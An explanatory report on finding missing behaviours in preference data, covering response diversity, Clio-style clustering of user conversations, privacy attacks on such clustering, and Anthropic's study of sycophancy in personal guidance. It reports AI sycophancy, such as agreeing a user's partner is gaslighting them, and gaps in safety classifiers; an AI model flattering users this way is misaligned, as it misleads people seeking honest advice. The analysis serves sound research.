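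To test whether a wider range of candidate responses improves training, the researchers took 5,463 prompts from PRISM, a public preference dataset. They used three sources of responses: independent samples from one model, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and NC samples from one model. For each value, a GPT-4o judge picked the response that expressed it best, and the researchers trained Llama models on the results. These are the win rates of the 8-billion-parameter model, trained with direct preference optimization, against the original. An unchanged model would score 50%.

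| Value | One model, independent samples | 21 models | One model, NC samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

NC samples from one model were much better than ordinary samples from 21 models. The other training methods mostly showed the same pattern. An exception came when ten chosen responses were put in the 8-billion-parameter model's prompt to make it express survival values. The result was 43% with NC samples and 49% with responses from the 21 models.

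These results show that developers can sometimes fill a response gap without hand-written demonstrations, but not that comparisons alone are enough. Before direct preference optimization, the researchers trained each model to imitate the chosen responses, so those responses served as synthetic demonstrations. For traditional values, imitation alone brought the 8-billion-parameter model to 70%, and the comparisons then raised it to 81%. The same judge chose the responses and graded the final models. This is a fair way to compare sources of responses, but a model that learned one of the judge's mistakes would get credit for it. The researchers consider the evidence for NC sampling weaker than the evidence against ordinary sampling because they measured only two value dimensions.

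A prompt for "diverse values" might produce four refusals of the bereaved user's request, one religious and another brisk. The developer can instead describe the wanted message in the prompt. If some of the results are good, raters can compare them with refusals. If the model still refuses, or writes greeting-card verse every time, someone may have to write the message by hand.

### Differences that carry no lesson

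A reward model can learn the wrong thing even from a pair that includes the wanted behaviour. If the birthday message is longer than the refusal and uses more affectionate language, the model may learn to favour length or endearments. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues that such irrelevant differences make it hard to tell what the preference was for. To address this, the researchers sampled a response from the model they wanted to train, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had GPT-4-turbo improve it with as few changes as possible. The revision became the preferred response and the original became the rejected one.

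They made 32,000 pairs this way, and also tried having the same stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, write the preferred responses from scratch. Average word overlap within a pair was 43% for the revised pairs and 24% for those written from scratch. On MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, the original model scored about 41%. Training on the revised pairs added up to 7.65 points, while the best result from the same training method on the pairs written from scratch was a loss of 1.70 points.

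The gain depended heavily on the training method, though. The 7.65 points came from the best of 18 checkpoints, which averaged a gain of 2.93. With ordinary direct preference optimization, training on the revised pairs added at most 0.55 points, while training on pairs of the model's own responses, ranked by GPT-4-turbo, added up to 4.00. The study used 2024 models, and it asked for general improvements in clarity, correctness and engagement, so it doesn't show how well revision adds a specific missing behaviour.

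The method that worked best with the revised pairs is relevant to missing behaviour. Direct preference optimization only widens the gap between the two responses, so it can make both less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used the loss

−σ(r_w) + σ(r_l),

where r_w and r_l are the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, defined as in direct preference optimization. This loss pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down separately. If the policy almost never writes the birthday message, the developer needs the message itself to become more likely, and a wider gap doesn't guarantee that.

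Revising a response works well when the wanted behaviour is only one part of it. For example, if a developer adds a sentence of acknowledgement to a birthday message and changes nothing else, the two versions differ only in that sentence. Turning a refusal into a birthday message changes almost everything, so the developer would need several such pairs, with different lengths and tones, so that no irrelevant feature always appears in the preferred response.

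### Pairs that are too similar

A high share of near-identical pairs isn't necessarily bad if minimal differences are good. The developer has to know whether those differences include the wanted behaviour, and embeddings are a poor way to tell.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that language models give similar responses even to open-ended requests. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the responses appeared to form two clusters, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the earlier paper compared responses to the same prompt with responses to unrelated prompts, which are bound to look very different. They found that when two responses to the same prompt expressed different ideas, half of the pairs still had a cosine similarity above about 0.7,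 and 20 to 32% exceeded 0.8, the threshold *Artificial Hivemind* used for convergence. A developer who treated every pair above 0.8 as near-identical would therefore discard many pairs with real differences.

Some repetition remains after this correction, because pairs in the original data exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label the metaphors for time in 750 new responses. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of them, weavers in 13.6%, and many other images in small numbers. Of the 617 responses that used a single metaphor, 85% used a river, so two drawn at random would both use one about 72% of the time. Labels like these show more clearly than a similarity score what raters would have to choose between.

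To measure the share of near-identical pairs, a developer needs a judge to compare what the responses do for the user. Two refusals with different wording count as the same, but two birthday messages count as different if only one acknowledges the loss. The judge needs written instructions about which differences matter.

The same check helps explain why a trait seems to have little effect on the preferences in a dataset. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring the personality traits that preference data encourage, gives politeness a strength of 0.14 in MultiPref, 0.15 in PRISM and 0.01 in data from a chatbot arena. Arena users may care less about politeness, or they may have compared responses that were about equally polite. Counting the pairs that differ in politeness would help distinguish between these explanations.

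### The quality and spread of the candidates

A developer can also score every response to a prompt and look at the average and the spread. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, plot each prompt using

quality μ = (1/n) Σ sᵢ and variability v = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − μ)²,

where s₁ to s_n are the scores of its n responses. Suppose a judge who knows what the developer wants scores four refusals to the bereaved user 2, 2, 3 and 3 out of 10. The quality is 2.5 and the variability is 0.25. If a good birthday message scoring 9 replaces one of the 3s, the quality rises to 4 and the variability to 8.5. Low quality with low variability is thus a warning that every response may lack the behaviour.

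Lee and colleagues built the map to select training data. They set aside the third of prompts with the highest variability, then split the rest into a high-quality and a low-quality group. In one experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with SimPO, a relative of direct preference optimization. Training on the high-quality group gave a win rate of 25% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark scored by a language model, compared with 18% for the full dataset, 5% for the low-quality group and 4% for the high-variability group. With direct preference optimization, the full dataset did slightly better than the high-quality group, and on a second dataset all the groups had similar results.

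High-variability prompts can be important for teaching a missing behaviour. A judge can easily choose a good birthday message over a refusal, but that comparison may be the only evidence the policy gets that the message is wanted. The researchers suggest that these prompts teach little because the better response is obvious, which may be true for average benchmark performance but is bad advice for missing behaviour. Selecting only the high-quality group would also discard prompts where every response lacks the behaviour, which are the ones a developer should investigate.

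The result also depends on the scorer. A reward model trained on comparisons between refusals may give gentle refusals high scores, which would place the bereaved user's request in the high-quality group. A reward model's average scores are also hard to compare between prompts because each prompt has its own free constant, though this doesn't affect the variability. Lee and colleagues scored responses another way, by their similarity to a reference answer from GPT-4o, at about half a cent per prompt. If the reference is a refusal, this method may give refusals high scores too. The developer needs a judge given a description of the wanted behaviour, or a reference response that shows it.

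Their test for mislabelled data won't reveal the gap either. It computes the cosine similarity between the dataset's ratings of the responses and the map's scores, and treats a low value as a sign of bad labels. If four refusals have similar ratings and similar scores, the value is close to 1 and the labels look reliable.

### Checking a sample

A developer can take all three measurements on the same sample of responses. The results for four kinds of request might look like this, with quality out of 10:

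| Request and wanted behaviour | Responses that show it | Average quality | Variability | Pairs that do the same thing | Likely situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roast chicken, with a safe temperature | 45% | 7 | 4 | 30% | Raters can already compare both kinds |
| Wedding speech, kept to the requested length | 4% | 5 | 1.5 | 70% | The behaviour is rare, so prompt for it |
| Message from a dead parent | 0 of 300 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 95% | The behaviour is missing |
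| Condolence letter, without clichés | 97% | 8 | 0.4 | 85% | The policy already does what is wanted |

The last two rows have similar figures for variability and near-identical pairs. The judge's quality ratings distinguish them here, but only because the judge knows what the developer wants. If the developer measures the current policy, the figures describe only new comparisons. Pairs already in the dataset may come from an earlier policy or another model, so the developer has to examine their responses separately.

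All of this assumes the developer can name the behaviour to look for. Before their main survey, Zhang, Milli and colleagues ran a smaller study with about 200 people in each country. Participants could describe a better response when none of those shown suited them, and for four other prompts they wrote the response they wanted. An option like "none of these, because..." is easy to add to a rating task. Without it, a rater who dislikes both refusals still has to pick one, and that choice enters the dataset as a preference.

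## Grouping real user conversations to find unmet needs

Conversations with a deployed assistant can suggest missing behaviours that its developer hadn't thought to look for. But a popular assistant receives millions of messages a day, too many for employees to read, and many contain things that users wouldn't want an employee to see. Anthropic's Clio system, published in December 2024, has a language model read a sample of conversations and shows analysts only descriptions of groups of them. By August 2026 Anthropic had renamed it Anthropic Insights. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies with it.

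### How Clio builds a map of use

Clio starts with a random sample. Tamkin and colleagues sometimes sampled whole conversations and sometimes sampled the assistant's responses, keeping at most one from each conversation. When they sampled responses, a conversation with 20 responses was nearly 20 times as likely to be included as a conversation with one. This gives more weight to long conversations, including those in which a user keeps trying to get a better answer.

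Clio then extracts attributes of each conversation, called facets. A program can compute some facets, such as the number of turns. For others, Claude answers a question about the conversation, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" Claude is told to use at most two sentences and to leave out names, places and other proper nouns. For the bereaved user, the answer might be "to write a birthday message in the style of a parent who has died", or just "to write a birthday message in the style of a parent". If the answer omits the death, later stages can't recover that detail.

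The next stage turns each answer into an embedding of 768 numbers and groups the embeddings with k-means. K-means starts with k centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Anthropic uses up to many thousands of clusters but keeps the exact numbers secret because they would indicate how much coordinated misuse could escape notice. Clio embeds the answers, not the conversations, so the wording of the question affects which conversations are grouped together. A question about the task would probably put the birthday message near greeting cards, while a question about the user's circumstances might put it near requests for help with a eulogy.

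A stronger model then reads 50 summaries from inside each cluster and the 50 closest from outside it, and writes a short name and a two-sentence description for the cluster. Thousands of clusters are too many to read, so the model arranges them in a hierarchy. It takes about 40 neighbouring clusters at a time, proposes broader categories, merges duplicates and assigns each cluster to the category that fits best. For example, Clio put a request to write a caption for a marketing video under social media captions, then under social media content, then under digital marketing.

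Clio also protects privacy by dropping clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts. A model then audits the remaining descriptions and removes any that contain private information. Analysts can then colour the map by another facet, such as language or the share of requests that Claude refused.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations averaging 1,000 tokens each would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices. Facet extraction accounted for $45 of this, mostly for reading the conversations. A second question with a one-number answer would therefore add about $33, so a developer can afford to ask quite a few.

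### How accurate the map is

To test Clio, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on subjects from 20 known categories. Clio grouped them without seeing the categories, then assigned each group to one of the 20. It placed 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about illegal or unethical subjects, accuracy was 84%. The researchers attributed part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness, which affected both the summaries and the quality of the test conversations.

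This is good evidence that Clio can recover broad subjects, but weaker evidence that it can find unmet needs. The 20 categories averaged about 970 conversations each, so the test contained no rare subjects at that level. Clio also received the correct list of categories before the final step. When it generated its own categories, it put many questions about geopolitics in one for explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology.

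The researchers also checked real conversations by hand. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that about 3% of conversations didn't clearly belong in their cluster. The summaries' main fault was leaving out some requests from long conversations. Even a perfect summary wouldn't entirely solve this, because each conversation goes into only one cluster. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations covered more than one topic in May 2026. If the bereaved user first asked for help with a work email, his conversation might appear only under emails.

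### Comparing two measurements for each cluster

Clustering conversations shows what people ask for, but a cluster may be large because the assistant handles those requests well. To find weak signal, a developer can add a second measurement to each cluster and look for clusters where it doesn't match the cluster's size.

Tamkin and colleagues did this to find errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers, which are programs that flag harmful conversations. They had Claude rate 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71 across clusters, and the clusters where they differed revealed both missed harms and false alarms. Some clusters had high ratings but few flags. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit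 text, for example, and flagged only 31% of a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Other clusters had many flags but low ratings, including advice on CVs, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

A correlation of 0.71 between concern rating and flag rate leaves room for many exceptions. If both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, the best straight-line prediction of a cluster's flag rate is 0.71 times its concern rating, with a typical error of √(1 − 0.71²), or about 0.70. A cluster whose concern rating is 2 standard deviations above average has a predicted flag rate about 1.4 standard deviations above average. If its actual flag rate is only average, that is about two typical errors below the prediction. With 2,000 clusters and bell-shaped errors, about 100 would be at least that far from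 the prediction in either direction, so it makes sense to read the largest and most extreme ones first.

Comparing clusters is more reliable than comparing single conversations because averaging reduces noise. But if both measurements are wrong in the same way about a whole cluster, the cluster will look normal. Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern ratings as the truth after finding a rank correlation of 0.84 between those ratings and human ratings on 200 conversations. Some of the exceptions may therefore come from errors in the ratings rather than in the classifiers.

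A failure rate can replace the flag rate. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a project that collects conversations along with users' ratings and notes on the outcome, reports a failure rate for each type of request. Something went wrong in 45 of its 194 coded conversations, or 23%. The average satisfaction rating was 4.54 when nothing failed and 3.02 when something did. Ratings fell less for some failures than for others. Conversations with factual errors averaged 3.57, while those in which the model misinterpreted the request averaged 2.80. These averages come from only 7 and 15 conversations, but the difference is plausible because users are unlikely to lower their ratings for errors they don't notice. The failure rates for individual request types are also rough in a sample this small. If 5 of 20 conversations fail, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 11% to 47%.

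Reward uncertainty could also serve as the second measurement, although this is an inference, since Tamkin and colleagues didn't try it. For each sampled request, a program would take two responses from the policy, score them with an ensemble of reward models, and record the standard deviation of the margins. Clio already accepts facets that a program computes, so analysts could see a cluster's average without seeing any conversation. For 100,000 conversations, the results might look like this:

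| Cluster | Conversations | Failure rate | Standard deviation of margins | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3,000 | 4% | 0.2 | The data and the responses are both adequate |
| Debugging code | 16,000 | 15% | 0.3 | The policy lacks skill, or the reward models share an error |
| Messages in another person's voice | 4,000 | 12% | 1.1 | The data probably lack something |
| Interpreting dreams | 500 | 3% | 1.0 | The data may be thin, but the policy copes |

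Debugging has 2,400 failures, compared with 480 for messages in another person's voice, so a developer who counted only failures would start there. But more preference data might do little for debugging, because the reward models already agree on it. Looking only at uncertainty might lead a developer to spend money on conversations about dreams, where users are getting what they want. It would also tend to miss gaps where the policy writes only refusals.

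A cluster's average can hide a serious failure too. Suppose 200 of the 4,000 messages involve someone who has died, and the assistant fails on 80% of those but only 8% of the others. The failure rate for the whole cluster is about 12%. Splitting the cluster by whether the user mentions a death would reveal the difference, but only if someone thought to check that facet.

Topic may also be the wrong way to group failures. *FailureScope* (2026) clustered benchmark tasks and found that grouping them by which models failed them gave more compact, better separated clusters than grouping them by their text. Such clusters don't necessarily help anyone fix a model, but the result suggests that a cluster of conversations about debugging could mix several unrelated weaknesses, some of which also affect other clusters.

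Sometimes the clusters reveal a failure without a second measurement. *Taxi* (2026), a system for analysing AI agents, groups the individual steps that agents take. Its users reported five cases in which a cluster exposed a problem they would otherwise have missed. In one, agents in many separate runs kept trying to use a tool that wasn't installed, then gave up. In another, an expired credential had caused a cluster of almost identical login failures. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that fixing a cluster of failures may require repairing the software around the model rather than adding training data.

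If the problem is in the model, the failure rate for each group can guide data collection. *EvalTree* (2025) does this with benchmark questions. It identifies the specific capabilities a model is weak in and generates synthetic training data for those, rather than for a general subject such as mathematics. Anthropic's 2026 study of personal guidance, covered in the next section, did something similar with real conversations.

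### Requests too rare to form a cluster

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviours, even when the consequences could be serious. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), for example, reports that about 0.002% of the 250,000 conversations analysed contained requests that violated the company's election policies. That is about five conversations, almost certainly too few to form their own cluster.

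Rare requests usually end up inside a larger cluster, because k-means assigns every conversation to some centre. If they form their own cluster, it may fall below the minimum size. Anthropic also merges some undersized clusters, so a published cluster can combine unrelated activities.

The best remedy is to filter the conversations before clustering them. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude answer yes or no to whether each conversation related to US politics or voting, then clustered only those that did. A developer could do the same for requests involving someone who has died. If one conversation in 20,000 contains such a request, finding 100 of them means screening 2 million conversations, which would cost about $650 at the prices in Clio's estimate. Suppose the filter catches 90 of the 100 but also lets through 1% of the other conversations. Those 90 would then be among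 about 20,000 others, where they are much more likely to form a cluster than 100 among 2 million.

This works only for needs that the developer already suspects. To find others, the developer can filter by outcome and keep the conversations that seem to have gone badly. If the assistant fails on 80% of requests for messages from the dead but on only 5% of all conversations, those requests will be 16 times as common in the filtered set, at one in 1,250. The developer needs a reliable way to recognise failure for this to work.

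### Questions and labels that invent problems

Recognising failure is harder than recognising a topic. Anthropic warns in its 2026 guidance that if a question requires an answer for every conversation, Claude will give one even when the conversation doesn't support it. If an analyst asks for a criticism of a conversation where Claude behaved well, Claude will find one. In the guidance's hypothetical example, Claude is asked about each user's attitude to running and might conclude that a user who wants book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit still.

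Asking "What did the assistant do wrong?" about every conversation is a bad way to look for weak signal, because it would fill the map with faults, most of them trivial. Anthropic recommends including an option such as "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to select conversations first. A developer could first ask whether the response did what the user wanted, with "yes", "partly", "no" and "can't tell" as the choices, and ask what went wrong only when the answer is "partly" or "no".

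The labels can also make conversations sound more harmful than they are, because Clio's prompts tell the model to describe harmful content specifically and to slightly prefer cluster names that make the harm clear. This helps safety staff find real abuse, but the model can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice", or a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". Anthropic advises against using cluster descriptions to estimate how common a harm is. Cluster sizes are unreliable too, because two runs on the same data produce different clusters. The guidance recommends using fixed categories for counting and open-ended clusters to understand what each category contains.

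Clio's published accuracy figures don't show whether it judges failures correctly, because the manual checks and the synthetic test covered topics. Anthropic says nobody should cite the figures to support clusters that describe Claude's behaviour or a user's emotions. In *MonitrLLM*, most failures became clear only when coders read the user's note on the outcome alongside the transcript. A model that sees only the transcript may therefore miss many of them, since a user who leaves after a useless answer may look the same as one who leaves satisfied.

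Mistakes in the questions are also hard to catch when privacy rules prevent researchers from reading the conversations. Anthropic's teams revise their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups in the pilot tested theirs on WildChat, where they could read everything, but that dataset contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic. Anthropic reports that some questions worked on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. It withheld all the results of one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected the wording had caused this problem. A developer can reduce the risk by also testing questions on conversations from its own product that users have agreed to let people read.

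### Conversations that never reach the map

Business traffic is largely missing from the published maps. Tamkin and colleagues' published results and the studies in the 2026 pilot exclude Anthropic's Team, Enterprise and API customers, so needs that arise mainly at work, such as reviewing a drug safety report, may be rare or absent. Some of this traffic may also become harder to study. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) reports that business customers can now keep the logs used to detect misuse in their own cloud storage and receive the alerts without anyone at Anthropic reading them. A customer could in principle run its own clustering and share only the descriptions, but it would need a reason to do so.

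People also stop asking for things they expect an assistant to refuse or do badly. If most people assume an assistant won't write a message in the voice of their dead parent, the cluster of these requests will be small even if many would value such a message. A low count can mean low demand or low expectations, and it's impossible to tell which from the conversations alone.

Asking people what they wish for can reveal some needs that never appear in the logs. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, a study published in March 2026 asked nearly 81,000 Claude.ai users how they use AI, what they dream it could make possible and what they fear. But the participants were volunteers who still used the product, so the study probably missed many people who had given up on it. A general hope, such as help with grief, also doesn't show what kind of response the person would want.

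### Tests of privacy

In Anthropic's first privacy test, about 10% of 5,000 raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group. The share fell to 1.5% in Claude's summaries and to zero in the final cluster descriptions. A language model made these judgments, and it had been 98% accurate on a set of 1,237 examples.

Outside tests in 2026 gave more mixed results. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations, then clustered the conversations. When the cluster summaries quoted example conversations, they leaked planted strings in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Clio tells its models to leave identifying details out of descriptions, so this result applies more to summaries that quote users than to Clio. Publishing only clusters of at least 25 conversations and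 automatically redacting identifiers reduced the leaks to zero.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio against an attacker who knows a few facts about a person and can add conversations to the data. The targets were synthetic medical conversations mixed with chats from WildChat. With one family of open models, the attacker could extract the person's illness from 65% of the target conversations and was nearly always right. With Claude models, the attack succeeded for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for guessing from the known facts alone. Those runs used about 1,000 chats. With 100,000 chats and Claude models, an attacker who knew five of the person's symptoms could confidently identify the illness for 2% of targets.

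Anthropic commissioned an outside test before releasing the pilot's results. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London had two weeks to try to identify users from the published clusters. They identified no one, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description contained phrases distinctive to that software. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy violation, since the link revealed nothing about any person or organization.

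The two tests assumed different attackers, so their results don't conflict. The Imperial researchers worked only from the published results. Anthropic argues that planting conversations is impractical, since an attacker wouldn't know a study's dates in advance and the planted text would have to survive random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know more, and that a privacy test should assume a stronger attacker than the most likely one. They tested neither the live system nor Anthropic's manual review, so their percentages aren't estimates of the real risk. Annamalai and colleagues do show that Clio's protections can fail together, and they conclude that systems like Clio need formal guarantees. One of them, Peter Kairouz, helped develop Google's systems that offer such guarantees.

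### Systems with formal guarantees

Clio's privacy depends on how well its models follow instructions, which could change when Anthropic replaces them. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a system at Google that uses differential privacy instead. Adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any result only slightly:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

Here M is the system, x and x′ are two datasets that differ by one conversation, E is any set of possible outputs, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 1, switching from one dataset to the other can raise the probability of an output in E to at most about 2.7 times its original value, plus δ. The guarantee holds whatever an attacker knows and however the language models behave.

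Urania adds random noise to the cluster centres and sizes, and skips any cluster whose noisy size falls below a threshold. For each sampled conversation, a language model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list, which has about 200 entries in some versions. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the cluster description from the most frequent keywords without seeing any conversations.

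If the privacy setting for cluster sizes is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 conversations, which hardly matters in a cluster of 100. Most of the information loss comes from the threshold and the keywords. A cluster of requests like the bereaved user's might produce "birthday", "message", "mother" and "grief", which would fit requests for a condolence card equally well. The developer would see the topic but couldn't tell that users want a message in their mother's voice.

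A newer Google system, described in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025), gives analysts only noisy counts, with no descriptions. It processes the data in secure hardware that hides it even from the people who run the system, and a language model labels each transcript. Slides that USENIX published in June 2026 give a setting of ε = 1 per user, not per conversation, for discovering labels. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* names finding failure modes as one purpose of such analysis. Noisy counts could be enough to compare failure rates across known types of request, but an analyst would learn much less about an unfamiliar type than from a Clio description.

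### What higher minimums would hide

After the Imperial test, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies. A description of a larger group is less likely to identify any one user, but a higher minimum also hides more of the rare requests that a developer may be looking for.

Anthropic doesn't publish its minimums, but if the minimum were 50 in a sample of 250,000 conversations, a request would have to appear in at least one in 5,000 conversations to form a visible cluster, even with perfect clustering. If the minimum were 500, it would have to appear in at least one in 500. A request that occurs once in 20,000 conversations would appear about 12 times in the sample, too few to meet either minimum.

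*CanaryBench* measured this effect on its synthetic data. The minimum of 25 reduced the number of published clusters by 41%, from 54 to 32. This removed many of the less common kinds of conversation, but the lost clusters contained only about 7% of the planted strings, and therefore probably a similar share of the conversations.

Larger samples can make up for higher minimums if enough people make the request. A request that appears in one in 20,000 conversations should appear about 500 times in a sample of 10 million, which would cost about $4,900 to analyze at Clio's 2024 rate. However, Anthropic also applies the minimum to combinations of clusters. A developer who splits messages in another person's voice by whether someone has died, and then by language, may soon have groups too small to report.

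Anthropic applies different rules when it looks for abuse. Its safety runs have no minimum cluster size and no privacy audit of the descriptions, and staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Only a few authorized employees can see the results, and some of them may read conversations flagged for policy violations. One run found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation violated Anthropic's policies, but further investigation showed that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic banned them.

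Removing the minimums would help find innocent needs too, but it would be harder to justify. The bereaved user has broken no rule, and privacy protections exist for conversations like his. A developer could instead study conversations from people who agree to share them, or let users report a bad response and describe what they wanted. Both methods depend on volunteers, and someone who has just lost a parent may be less willing than most to take part.

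## A published case: from user conversations to training data on relationship advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (30 April 2026) covers the whole process from a sample of user conversations to new training data and a measured result. The study dealt with sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. For example, Claude might agree that a user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only the user's side.

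Reward-model disagreement would probably miss this failure, because people like being agreed with. Live Science's *AI for breakup texts?* covers an experiment, published in *Science* in March 2026, in which more than 2,400 people chatted with sycophantic and non-sycophantic models. Participants found the sycophantic responses more trustworthy and were more likely to want to use that model again, yet they thought both kinds of model were equally objective. If raters have the same tastes, reward models trained on their preferences would probably all learn to favor flattery, so they wouldn't disagree about it. Anthropic doesn't report using reward-model uncertainty at any stage.

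### From a million conversations to a failure rate

Anthropic used its privacy-preserving analysis tool on 1 million claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026, which came to about 639,000 after keeping one per user. A classifier then selected the conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job, and excluded requests for facts or general opinions. About 38,000 conversations, or 6%, qualified. The share may be higher elsewhere. In *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils*, Guyot (2026) puts life advice at nearly 15% of ChatGPT conversations, though the definitions probably differ.

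Anthropic sorted the guidance conversations into nine domains: relationships, career, personal development, finance, law, health, parenting, ethics, and spirituality. A conversation that covered several domains counted only under the most prominent one.

Another classifier checked for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly. It flagged 9% of guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

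The rates imply that about 1,130 of the 639,000 conversations, or one in 570, were sycophantic ones about relationships. A map of topics alone would not have revealed this.

### Number of failures or failure rate

Anthropic focused on relationship advice because that domain had the most sycophantic conversations. A domain's contribution to the overall sycophancy rate is its share of conversations multiplied by its own sycophancy rate. Relationship advice made up 12% of conversations and had a sycophancy rate of 25%, so it contributed 3 percentage points of the overall 9%.

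The post gives no share for spirituality, but ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026) reports that it made up less than 5% of guidance conversations and was a third as common as relationships, which implies about 4%. The health rate below comes from a weaker source, The Diff's *The secret demand map*, a guide for startup founders based on the study. The last row is the remainder after subtracting the others.

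| Domain | Share of guidance conversations | Sycophancy rate | Points of the overall 9% | Sycophantic conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 12% | 25% | 3.0 | 1,130 |
| Spirituality | about 4% | 38% | 1.5 | 570 |
| Health and wellness | 27% | 2.9% | 0.8 | 290 |
| The other six | about 57% | about 6.5% | 3.7 | 1,400 |

Halving the sycophancy rate in relationship conversations would prevent about as many failures as eliminating sycophancy from spirituality conversations. That is a good reason to start with relationships if every failure does the same harm and every domain takes the same effort to fix.

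The harms are unlikely to be equal, though. According to ThePrint, the study rated 94% of legal conversations as high-stakes or higher, along with 82% of those about parenting, 81% about health and 80% about finance. If a sycophantic response about health were four times as harmful as one about relationships, the two domains would be about equally urgent, despite the low rate in health.

Some evidence also suggests that relationships deserve priority because of the potential for harm. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude was undermining people's judgment. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports that about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and that rates of potential harm were highest in relationships, lifestyle and health.

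A count of failures also depends on how the analyst divides conversations into categories. If Anthropic had split relationships into romance, family and friendship, with equal traffic and equal failure rates, each would have contributed 1 point and spirituality would have come first with 1.5. The failure rates would not have changed. A developer who chooses by count should check whether the top category leads only because it is broad.

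Failure rates have a different weakness because they depend heavily on what counts as a failure. Some of the sycophancy in spirituality conversations came from tarot and astrology, where Claude played a fortune teller and predicted what users hoped for. A user who asks for a tarot reading may want exactly that. How much of the 38% needs fixing depends on how the developer wants the assistant to treat such requests, and the developer can't settle that by collecting more data.

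Choosing domains by their total number of failures can also leave a small group's problem unaddressed indefinitely. People who seek spiritual guidance are more likely to get a sycophantic response than people who ask about relationships, but some larger domain will usually have more failures in total. Anthropic has said it hopes to extend the work to spirituality.

Measuring sycophancy left out other problems too. ThePrint reports that Claude acknowledged its limitations in 47% of guidance conversations, and in 72% of those with very high stakes. Whether Claude acknowledges its limitations may matter more than flattery to someone asking about a medication dose, especially since some users told Claude they couldn't reach or afford a professional. Anthropic plans separate evaluations for these high-stakes domains.

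### How much pushback explains

Anthropic then asked why relationship conversations had so much sycophancy. It found that users pushed back against Claude in 21% of them, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without.

These figures don't quite fit the overall rate of 9%. If users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations and 15% of the rest, they did so in about 15.7% of all guidance conversations. The overall sycophancy rate should then be

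0.157 × 18% + 0.843 × 9% ≈ 10.4%.

Even if every figure was rounded in the most favourable direction, the result would be about 9.9%. The 15% may be an average that gives small domains as much weight as large ones, or the rates may come from different samples. Anthropic's post doesn't explain the discrepancy, so it is safer to read 18% and 9% as a comparison than as exact parts of the total.

More frequent pushback can explain very little of the difference between domains. The sycophancy rate works out to about 6.8% outside relationship conversations, 18 points lower than within them. If pushback adds 9 points to the sycophancy rate in the conversations where it occurs, an extra 6 points of pushback would raise a domain's rate by only 0.06 × 9, or about half a point. Pushback could explain more if it affected Claude much more strongly in relationship conversations than elsewhere, but Anthropic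 doesn't give separate figures.

It also isn't clear that pushback causes sycophancy. The classifier checks whether Claude keeps its position when challenged, so a challenge gives Claude one more way to be rated sycophantic. Length may also matter, because a longer conversation has more chances for both pushback and sycophancy. ThePrint reports an average of 22 turns for relationship conversations and fewer than 7 for parenting, where only 7.9% of users pushed back.

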